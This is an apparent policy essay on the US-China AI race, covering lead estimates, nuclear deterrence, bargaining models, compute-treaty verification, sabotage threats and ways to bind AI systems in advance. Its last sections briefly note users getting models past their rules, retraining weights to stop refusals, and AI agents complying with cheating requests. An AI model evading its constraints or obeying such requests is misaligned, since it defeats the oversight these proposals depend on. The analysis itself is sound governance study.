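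Most people in this debate assume that the United States might pull ahead and that China might attack to prevent it. The United States would then be the rising state, although it is already stronger, and China would be the declining state, even if its economy and armed forces kept growing.

### How a lead could grow, and how large it is now

AI can help with AI research, so each generation of systems can speed up work on the next. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a small lead could widen quickly once one group automates this research, because chips and algorithms can still improve a great deal. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects and turn its lead into economic, industrial and finally military superiority.

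Suppose a country is seven months ahead of its rival when automated research makes its progress ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point seven months later, the leader has made 70 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival then faces systems that would once have taken almost six years to develop.

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

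Newer comparisons set closed models against open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons show roughly how far behind China is. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. The gap is wider for hacking and other cyber skills, which have more direct military uses. Barry put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two other Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

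The general gap has not clearly narrowed over the past year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Still, China has kept up despite far less private investment. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model scored 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one, while private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

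So far, followers have caught up with each advance within months. Delaney adds that a country that can keep stealing its rival's models may never fall far behind. But these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, so the true American lead may be larger. China also has less compute, so even with an equally good model it may run far fewer copies.

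Even a large early lead in AI might not last. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that countries that fall behind at first could later outperform the early leaders if they manage damaging AI accidents better.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Patell and Guest list several ways a lead in AI might become military dominance: new "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and influence operations precise enough to undermine a foreign government. Others hope for a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack, or for economic growth too fast for any rival to match.

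Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that any of this would let one nuclear power dominate another. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that the leading state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Delaney, who takes the danger of a decisive advantage more seriously than Fearon does, also thinks a disarming attempt could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

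Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. A country could smuggle small bombs across a border, as traffickers do with drugs, or use underwater drones to carry them into ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo.

Wealth would not solve the leader's problem either. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. One of two specialists on AI and nuclear deterrence interviewed by Rodriguez said that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can still raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough.

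Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest, but it allows for smaller losses. He accepts that the first country to use advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory of marginal importance, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional forces for a time. For example, China could lose bargaining power over Taiwan without fearing for its survival. That would be the older kind of commitment problem, in which the shift in power is large but incomplete.

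He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers the idea fanciful. Others' estimates differ widely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also by Delaney, gives a more than 50 percent chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question for some time replied that the chance was below 10 percent.

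### What is different from 1900

Around 1900, Britain was the leading state and had to judge whether a rising United States would show restraint. With AI, the state that has to promise restraint may already be the leader. A leader has more to offer than a newcomer, but its rivals start with less power to punish it if it breaks its promise.

The American navy also belonged to the government that Britain was dealing with. Private companies now build the strongest American AI systems, so a promise from Washington does not automatically bind the people who control them. Patell and Guest argue that rivals will still treat these systems as American power. The government already buys AI from the companies, with military contracts worth up to $200 million for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it may become more involved in their work. Rivals may also assume close ties even where few exist. When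 DeepMind, a Google company, built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw it as a sign of American state power.

Karl Mueller, however, suggests in his chapter of the collection that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use a private laboratory's invention. Such doubts would make the United States look less dangerous but also make its promises less valuable.

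A country's progress in AI is harder for rivals to observe than its construction of battleships. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute a country has, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But a country may secretly control a data centre in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a building full of chips is serving customers or training a military system. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same chips. A rival may therefore know roughly how much compute a country has without knowing what AI systems it is building.

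The speed of AI progress affects how a rival can respond. Delaney points out that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A lead that grew over months or a few years would be slow enough for China to notice and fast enough to frighten it. Even then, China might misjudge the lead, because many influential people there doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence, and spies can report on a project more easily than they can predict its effects.

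Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress would make war more likely. In Powell's model, a sudden shift is more dangerous than a gradual one. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI systems arrive, when governments are likely to misjudge one another, so a fast and open race might be safer. Brundage, however, argues that racing makes developers neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is weakest in assuming that the race would be open, because companies and governments in a race have good reasons to hide their best work.

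### How much trust a total shift would require

In the calculation used to explain Britain's confidence, immediate war was worth 0.70 to a declining state with a 0.8 chance of winning. If it chose peace, a restrained rival would later leave it 0.9 of the disputed good and an unrestrained one 0.4, so it had to think restraint at least 53 percent likely to prefer peace.

With a decisive strategic advantage, the declining state's later chance of winning falls to zero. If the stronger state would also lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to leave its rival anything, and the 0.4 becomes 0. With q as the probability of restraint, peace is worth at most

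0.1 + 0.9 × [0.9q + 0 × (1 − q)] = 0.1 + 0.81q.

This equals 0.70 when q is 0.60/0.81, or about 74 percent.

That figure assumes that a preventive war would cost the declining state only 0.1. An attack on American data centres could lead to nuclear war, so the cost might be much higher. If it were 0.6, war would be worth only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, and the declining state would keep the peace if q were at least 0.10/0.81, or about 12 percent. If the cost rose above 0.7, the declining state would keep the peace even if its rival were certain to exploit it.

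Nuclear weapons could also protect the declining state after the shift. Suppose the stronger state is sure to win a later war but would lose 0.6 to nuclear retaliation. The stronger state can then credibly leave the declining state a share of up to 0.6, and peace is worth up to 0.64 + 0.27q. This reduces the belief needed to 22 percent, even if a preventive attack would bring only small losses.

| Stronger state's position after the shift | Cost of preventive war to the declining state | Belief in restraint needed for peace |
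|---|---|---|
| 70 percent chance of winning, loses 0.1 by fighting | 0.1 | 53% |
| Certain to win, loses nothing | 0.1 | 74% |
| Certain to win, loses nothing | 0.6 | 12% |
| Certain to win, loses 0.6 to retaliation | 0.1 | 22% |

The cost of war affects the result most, but other assumptions matter too. The calculation assumes the declining state has an 80 percent chance of stopping the shift permanently, whereas an attack on data centres might only delay it. If the chance of lasting success were 50 percent, a low-cost attack would be worth 0.40, and a 37 percent belief in restraint would be enough for peace. The calculation also assumes the declining state gets everything in dispute today, but nobody is offering China that. If it got only half for now, the belief in restraint needed for peace would rise from 74 to 80 percent in one case and from 12 to 19 percent in the other.

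China could also feel safe without trusting American intentions. Patell and Guest point out that it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Americans would use it to threaten China's survival. If China gave each of these three conditions a 50 percent chance, and they were independent, it would put the risk of exploitation at 12.5 percent. That is below the 26 percent risk it could accept even in the case that requires 74 percent confidence in restraint.

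### Penalties that shrink and aims that change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties for a state that wants to promise restraint before it gains such power. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that penalties large enough to matter to the state today may be trivial once it is far stronger. In their model, a public promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by exploiting its advantage.

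In the example where power shifts completely, the stronger state would gain 0.9 of the good in every period by breaking its promise. A one-time penalty would have to equal nine periods' worth of the whole good to outweigh that gain, compared with five when power shifted less. AI could also make the same penalty easier to bear by enlarging the economy. A fine equal to 5 percent of a country's annual output would be only half a percent if the economy grew tenfold.

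A bad reputation might not restrain the stronger state either. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought the United States had gained from it.

Even with an advantage decisive enough to win a confrontation with China, the United States might gain less from exploiting it than the example assumes. Delaney notes that a confrontation could divert resources from very fast growth at home and sacrifice trade, and that some risk to American cities might remain.

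The type shift problem is that a state's aims may change before it gains an advantage, or because it gains one. A new government may have different aims, and officials who were cautious when their rivals were equally strong may become ambitious once nobody can stop them. These officials have never held so much power, so their past conduct is poor evidence of how they would use it. Models of costly signals usually exclude such changes by assuming that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way.

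Patell and Guest show that even a convincing signal of present restraint fails if the chance of such a change is greater than c/V. Here c is how much worse off the weaker state would be with a preventive war than with lasting restraint, and V is how much worse off it would be if exploited. In the example, lasting restraint is worth 0.91 to the weaker state, war 0.70 and exploitation 0.10. So c is 0.21 and V is 0.81, and the weaker state can tolerate up to a 26 percent chance of a change, the same limit as before.

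The chance of a change also accumulates over time. The declining state could earlier tolerate a risk of just over 8 percent per period, but the limit falls to about 3.4 percent if an unrestrained government would leave it nothing. If each period is a year, a 3.4 percent risk adds up to about one chance in eight over a four-year presidential term. A preventive war that cost 0.6 would raise the limit to about 41 percent per period, so the fear of war could again compensate for a lack of trust.

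Patell and Guest add that restraint may not need to be permanent. If China expected to catch up within a few years, it would need to trust the United States only until then. The short gaps between released models make this a reasonable hope, unless the lead starts to grow on its own.

### How likely analysts think a preventive war is

Estimates of the risk of war rest on argument because no past case is similar enough to serve as a guide. At the high end, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

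Delaney breaks their prediction into separate claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, which could range from hacking to nuclear strikes. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

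The 25 percent covers only cases in which the United States gives way, so it is not an estimate of the risk of war. The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of a serious Chinese attack, including a 17 percent chance of an attack after which the United States would not back down. Some of those attacks would be cyberattacks that never led to open fighting. Delaney also concedes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response, so the probabilities depend on one another.

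He argues that China might hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to keep up. It might also find no obvious moment to act, because the United States could expand its data centres and training runs in small steps. Small steps can still lead to preventive war, as Krainin found, but China's leaders would first have to agree that a large loss was coming.

In the simplest game-theory model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of wonder weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Such a model shows how sabotage could be rational, but not how likely it is, because the payoffs are assumptions.

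Mueller is more doubtful. He argues that an attack would require both a motive and a failure of deterrence. China might even prefer to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, steal what it could and then use the technology better. He still thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the real state of the technology. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore treat an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, as a security risk in its own right.

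*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges a preventive war unlikely. It considers a state more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Some Americans who feared losing their country's advantage early in the Cold War also proposed a preventive attack. One objection was that the United States could not win quickly. A leader that trusted AI to give it a quick victory would have less reason to hold back.

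## Whether the historical methods could work for AI rivalry

The methods that eased earlier power transitions depended on the circumstances of the time. Britain could concede a border that would be hard for either side to move again, and navies could count one another's battleships. Whether such methods could work in the AI rivalry between the United States and China depends largely on how fast power shifts and whether China can anticipate the shift.

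### What the United States could share

Around 1900, Britain, the declining state, made most of the concessions. In AI, the United States is the rising state, so a settlement would have to give China something now that a later American government cannot take back.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to territory, because a country can keep using the chips it holds whatever the seller later decides. Selling them to China would also make the shift in power smaller, which is why American officials restrict the sales. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one China can buy under licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China tries to develop its own. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened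 the restrictions again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Chips are a weaker guarantee than land because they become outdated. Suppose the United States sold China enough chips to equal half of its own compute, and then multiplied its own compute by 2.5 every year. After three years, those chips would equal about 3 percent of American compute. A settlement based on chips would therefore need regular new deliveries, and each delivery would depend on American goodwill.

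Access to American models has a similar weakness, because a company that lets Chinese customers use its model over the internet can cut them off at any time. A copy of the model could not be taken back, but handing one over would give away most of the lead, and the recipient could remove its safeguards. Publishing every model a fixed number of months after its completion would limit the lead without ending it. But that still relies on a promise, which a government would be most tempted to break for its most powerful model.

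The United States could also promise China a share of the economic gains. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney argues that rivals do not object to an American superintelligence in itself. They would much rather accept one than risk a nuclear war if the United States could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and not dominate them.

Sharing could require giving up only a small fraction of output. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, 5 percent of its output would equal half of everything it produces today. A promise is also easier to enforce when a state gains little by breaking it. Deterring a state from exploiting a complete shift in power would take a penalty worth nine periods' good, but if the state gained only 0.05 per period by withholding a payment, a penalty worth half of one period's good would be enough.

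But payments would not make China secure, because it would depend on income from a government strong enough to stop paying and then make other demands. Sharing the gains could make a wider agreement more attractive, but it cannot replace limits on how the stronger state uses its power.

### Whether Taiwan can be kept separate

China and the United States disagree about whether to discuss Taiwan and technology together. Su (2026), in *Symbolic Summit Carries Vital Political Meaning*, sums up Beijing's agenda for the May summit as trade, technology and Taiwan, and lists restraint in American arms sales alongside easier export controls. The American think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, similarly thinks Beijing wants to prevent new export controls while encouraging Washington to press Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation (2026) argues that American decisions on Taiwan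 should follow the island's security needs and American law, and should not be used as leverage in negotiations with Beijing. Fox News reported that the White House account of the May meeting left Taiwan out, while the Chinese account put it at the centre.

Taiwan and the AI race affect each other, even though diplomats can discuss them separately. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so anyone who took control of the island or destroyed the factories would change the AI race. Taiwan therefore resembles the strategic territory in Fearon's model. New chip factories elsewhere would gradually weaken this link.

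The other link would remain, because an American military lead based on AI would change what each side could expect from a war over Taiwan. China might then see a reason to attack the island early, even if neither government had ever mentioned Taiwan in talks about AI.

The political scientist Charles Glaser proposed in 2015 that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan in return for China accepting the American military role in East Asia. He treated China as the rising state. If AI makes the United States the rising state instead, Washington has less reason to offer such a deal and China has more reason to want one quickly. The United States would also be giving up more than in 2015, because AI has made Taiwan's chip factories so valuable.

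### Why a grand bargain needs small steps

A grand bargain depends on a threat of war, and that threat is credible only while many rounds of arming remain. In the earlier example, at least 13 of the 30 rounds had to be left.

AI could make power shift in fewer, larger rounds. Suppose each round cut the declining state's chance of winning by 0.06 instead of 0.02 but cost no more than before. The shift would then take 10 rounds, with 9 remaining after the first breach. Compensating the rising state for the cost of those 9 rounds would take 0.083 of the good, averaged over time, whereas a war would waste 0.10, so the declining state would rather make concessions than fight. The rising state would foresee this and arm, and the bargain would fail from the start.

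If the whole shift in power came in one jump, the outcome would depend on whether the declining state found out before or after it happened. If it found out afterwards, it would have no further decline to prevent and so no reason to fight. If it found out beforehand, while its chance of winning was still 0.6, it could expect 0.55 from war and at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 from peace. Its threat to fight would then be as believable as a threat against a rival's first nuclear weapon, provided it could find the project and stop it in time.

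The commercial value of AI is another obstacle. In the model, arming only costs money, so the rising state saves by keeping the bargain. But American companies build AI mainly to earn money. If an advance pays for itself, there is no arming cost for China to cover, and small concessions would suit China better than war. The United States would also lose economic growth by stopping.

A bargain could cover only military AI, such as systems for finding submarines, but progress in civilian AI would still add to military strength. The bargain in the earlier example could survive outside changes that shifted the chance of winning by up to 0.095, so it might last through some years of slow progress but not through a sudden advance.

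Negotiators would also need a clear line that neither side may cross. In 1907 Britain and Russia could name the places where each would not seek railways. It is much harder to define a forbidden level of AI so that both governments would recognise a breach.

### What a limit on compute would cover

Advanced chips and the data centres that house them are the parts of AI that most resemble battleships, so most proposals for an AI treaty would limit compute.

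*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, describes limits based on a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. A treaty can define the threshold as a total number of calculations or as the speed at which a group of chips performs them. Inspectors then have to check that nobody uses compute above the threshold to break the agreement.

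*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a proxy for how dangerous an AI system is. Ideally, countries would restrict dangerous systems directly, perhaps by approving a developer's case that its system is safe, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write such rules. The paper also suggests that the United States may not need an agreement if strict chip controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve its lead. That might satisfy Washington, but a secure American lead would create a commitment problem for China, which couldn't rely on the United States to restrain itself later.

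Under a typical arrangement, each government would declare its large data centres, the chips in each and its biggest training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that declarations about nuclear material are correct and complete.

Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete. To check that it is correct, inspectors could count chips, read their serial numbers and measure how much electricity a site uses. They could also repeat small parts of a training run and compare the results with the developer's records. To check that it is complete, they would have to find undeclared chips. Few companies make advanced chips, so sales records would help, and a large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Smuggled chips at small sites would be much harder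 to find. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 116 days, while a hidden site with 5,000 chips would need more than six years. But suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, roughly the pace Epoch AI has estimated. After three years, the hidden site could train a system in 86 days that was as capable as one trained at the limit when the treaty began.

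The limit would therefore have to fall almost every year. Each cut would require a new negotiation or a formula both sides had already accepted. A limit on training would also not cover much of what a country can do with a finished model, because a country with more chips can run more copies of it.

### Inspecting AI without giving away the lead

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is severe for AI, because the information that would prove compliance is often what a rival wants to steal or use in an attack. A rival gains little from counting chips, but an inspector who reads training code learns how to build the system, and one who studies a data centre's power and cooling learns how to disable the centre.

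An AI equivalent of the INF Treaty's factory sensor might be a sealed device on a data centre's cables that reported only whether the traffic matched a permitted use. A cryptographic proof could also show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing everything in it.

These tools were not ready in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that earlier work on such proofs did not hide a model's architecture (its internal design), which developers often treat as highly sensitive. Cryptographic checks can also be extremely slow. By the paper's rough estimate, one would need 500,000 times as much compute.

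As of 2026, governments could start counting chips with existing techniques, but checking how those chips are used without exposing secrets remains largely a research problem. *How to Catch a GPU*, from July, assesses only whether the methods could work technically, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections to them.

A modest treaty could still be useful. If inspectors counted chips at declared sites and ran limited checks on the largest training runs, they would probably notice a country preparing a much bigger run than the treaty allowed, though they would probably miss a breakthrough in algorithms at a site that obeyed every limit.

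### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that cannot rely on inspections might rely on threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power spies on its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that looks like a bid for dominance. A state could start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and go on to bomb data centres and their power stations. To stabilise the arrangement, they propose that governments explain these steps to one another in advance and keep important AI facilities vulnerable to disruption.

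Debs and Monteiro's model of visible military investments offers some support for the idea. The idea appeals mainly because neither side has to believe the other's promises. But the threat works only if the declining state can recognise a dangerous project in time. As companies keep their best models private for longer, a rival will depend more on spies.

Suppose China watched 40 large American AI projects and, for each one, had a 2 percent chance per year of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 55 percent. Nuclear deterrence also carries a risk of false alarms, but a nuclear attack is much easier to recognize than progress in a laboratory.

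A reader who replied to Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like an ordinary commercial product, while its military uses develop slowly and out of sight. A government would find it hard to justify a dangerous attack to stop the latest small improvement.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. A six-month delay to American progress would not even cancel a seven-month lead, so China would have to attack again. Meanwhile, the United States could spread its chips over more sites, improve its defences and retaliate. It would also have good reasons not to leave its facilities vulnerable, because thieves and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses.

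The threat is therefore most believable against a single large project that the rival can identify early. Even then, it could start the war it is meant to prevent, so governments should treat it as a danger to manage rather than a substitute for an agreement.

### Joint projects with allies or with a rival

Joint AI projects would take one of two forms. The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed that the United States build the most advanced systems with its allies. In 2023, other researchers proposed that one international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, have the sole right to build them.

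A project among allies could restrain the United States if the chips, staff and data centres were in several countries and every member had to consent to important uses. But it would also combine the members' strength, and China might fear the whole group more than the United States alone. The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 likewise reassured Britain but not Germany. China is also building its own network. According to Asia Times, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

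A project that included China would be closer to the European Coal and Steel Community, because each country could see the joint work and would share in its results. But a country that left an AI project could take copies of the models and its scientists' knowledge with it, while steel mills stay where they are. The members would also have to share many of the secrets that make inspections difficult.

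In the earlier example, the institution left the rising state a third of the good, and the state would gain about 0.27 per period by leaving. If AI let it claim everything, it would gain about 0.67, so leaving would have to bring losses two and a half times as large to deter it.

Europe also had the United States as an outside protector. No country is strong enough to protect China and the United States from each other. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have some leverage because chipmakers depend on their factories or equipment. They could stop supplying a state that broke an agreement, but this would do little about the chips and models it already had. Most of them rely on American protection, so they would find it easier to punish China than the United States.

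China's nuclear weapons come closer to filling the American role, as long as they can survive a first strike. An agreement not to use AI to threaten each other's nuclear forces could therefore do more for peace than a joint laboratory, though it would raise the same verification problems.

A worldwide institution looks unlikely for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global rules that he said could constrain AI. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises a Chinese expert's view that AI governance must include the Global South and must not be a closed club run by a few technological powers.

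### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Britain around 1900 faced rivals more dangerous than the United States, but the United States and China now treat each other as their main competitor. AI accidents or terrorists' use of AI might give them a common threat. Root extends his model of the AI race to include misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these growing risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate.

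The official talks have mostly dealt with shared dangers of this kind. A round in 2024 produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats this agreement as part of the background to any further cooperation.

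When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, then described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries, according to Tian in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow the technology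 down (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026).

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

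The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions. Unless the governments put the agreement in writing, they could later disagree about its meaning, as Russia and the West did about Baker's 1990 assurance.

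These measures could keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war. They do little about the commitment problem, because a government could keep a human in charge of every military decision and still use an AI advantage to make new demands. They are also not costly signals so far, since neither country has given up chips, models or military systems to show restraint.

The warmth between the two leaders may not outlast their time in office. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That gives China little reassurance about the next American president. In the ABC News report, Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank sees the emphasis on contacts between the two countries' officials and armed forces as an attempt to prolong the stability.

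Officials on both sides also distrust each other's products. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, describes American security restrictions on Chinese technology and a Chinese database's warning of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. It says Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after the warning. The centre worries that such measures could undermine the AI dialogue.

The table below rates how much each method could ease the commitment problem between the United States and China. A hidden shift is one that China discovers only after it has happened.

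| Method | Gradual shift | Fast, visible shift | Fast, hidden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips, models or economic gains | Fair: the United States can keep supplying China, though Taiwan stays in dispute | Poor: what China receives today soon counts for little | Poor: the United States can stop sharing once it is far ahead |
| Grand bargain | Fair: many steps remain to fight over, but commercial AI is hard to stop | Poor: China's threat is credible only before the jump is complete | Poor: a war after the jump would prevent nothing |
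| Limits on compute | Fair: there is time to develop inspections and lower the limits | Fair if inspections already exist, because large sites are hard to hide | Poor: better algorithms can run on permitted chips |
| Threats of sabotage | Poor: no single step seems worth an attack | Fair: a large project is a clear target, but an attack could start a war | Poor: China does not know what to attack in time |
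| AI project among American allies | Fair if the allies can veto American actions | Poor: China sees a stronger group pulling ahead | Poor: China is outside the project and cannot check its work |
| AI project that includes China | Fair: both countries can come to depend on it | Poor: the gain from leaving may soon exceed any penalty | Poor: a member can work secretly outside the project |
| Low perceived threat | Fair: each side can watch how the other behaves, but governments change | Poor: China has little time to judge American intentions | Poor: calm may prevent an early war but gives China no protection afterwards |

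## Ways to bind AI systems and assets in advance

The older methods do little about a fast shift in power, because they rely on the rising state's later behaviour or on its rival having time to react. With AI, a government could build its promise into the software, chips and weapons it would need to break that promise, an option Britain and the United States lacked in 1900. Some of these devices exist in a weak form and others are in development, but the strongest are only proposals.

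### Costs that an aggressive state would also pay

Patell and Guest divide costly signals into four kinds, according to when a state pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public anger over a broken promise |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base in an ally's country |
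| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit in a third country |

Suppose a preventive war by China would cost the United States 10, and an aggressive American government would gain 90 by exploiting a decisive advantage. A restrained government would gain nothing that way, so it would pay at most 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 100, because peace would also preserve its chance to gain 90. It would match any sunk costs that a restrained government was willing to pay, and any installment costs, which fall due whether or not the government keeps its word, so neither kind of spending would help China tell the two governments apart.

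If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 90, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word, so China doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. Agreeing to the penalty usually doesn't reveal the government's kind, since both kinds would agree to it to avoid a war. But an aggressive government might rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects China to catch up. Such a government would reject a penalty above 100, which would reveal that it is aggressive.

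The main difficulty is finding a penalty that still hurts after power has shifted. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as deposits, than in public promises, because deposits do not depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a breach. Some sunk costs also reassure a rival by reducing a state's capabilities, as when the United States scrapped battleships in the 1920s. Destroying AI chips would work the same way.

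### Rules for models and laws on war

AI companies already publish model specifications or constitutions, which describe how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has promised in the UN Charter. A system that reliably followed such a rule would refuse to help subvert a foreign government, even on official orders. The government could also audit any removal of the rule and limit access to versions of the system without it.

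Today's training methods cannot guarantee this. Users often get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. China would therefore have to check the model in use as well as the published document. A model could also obey the rule while doing research that people later used to make weapons, or while helping to build a successor without the rule. Designers could try to make each system pass the rule on to its successor, but that would make a badly written rule harder to correct.

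American law already limits the president's use of force, though loosely. The War Powers Resolution requires a report to Congress within 48 hours and an end to unapproved hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and that those on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense.

Patell and Guest propose that Congress have a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. The wording would matter a great deal. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Covert action is another gap, because the president can sometimes inform only eight members of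 Congress, or explain afterwards. Congress has not passed any of the recent reform bills.

A legislative veto helps only if the legislature is more restrained than the president. Congress was the less restrained branch in 1912, when it exempted American ships from the Panama Canal tolls. President Wilson later had the exemption repealed. Congress could also repeal its own limits on first strikes, although a public repeal would at least warn China.

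### AI that follows treaties

Governments rely on people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to the press. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) warn that obedient AI agents would remove this check. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. They propose designing a state's agents to follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

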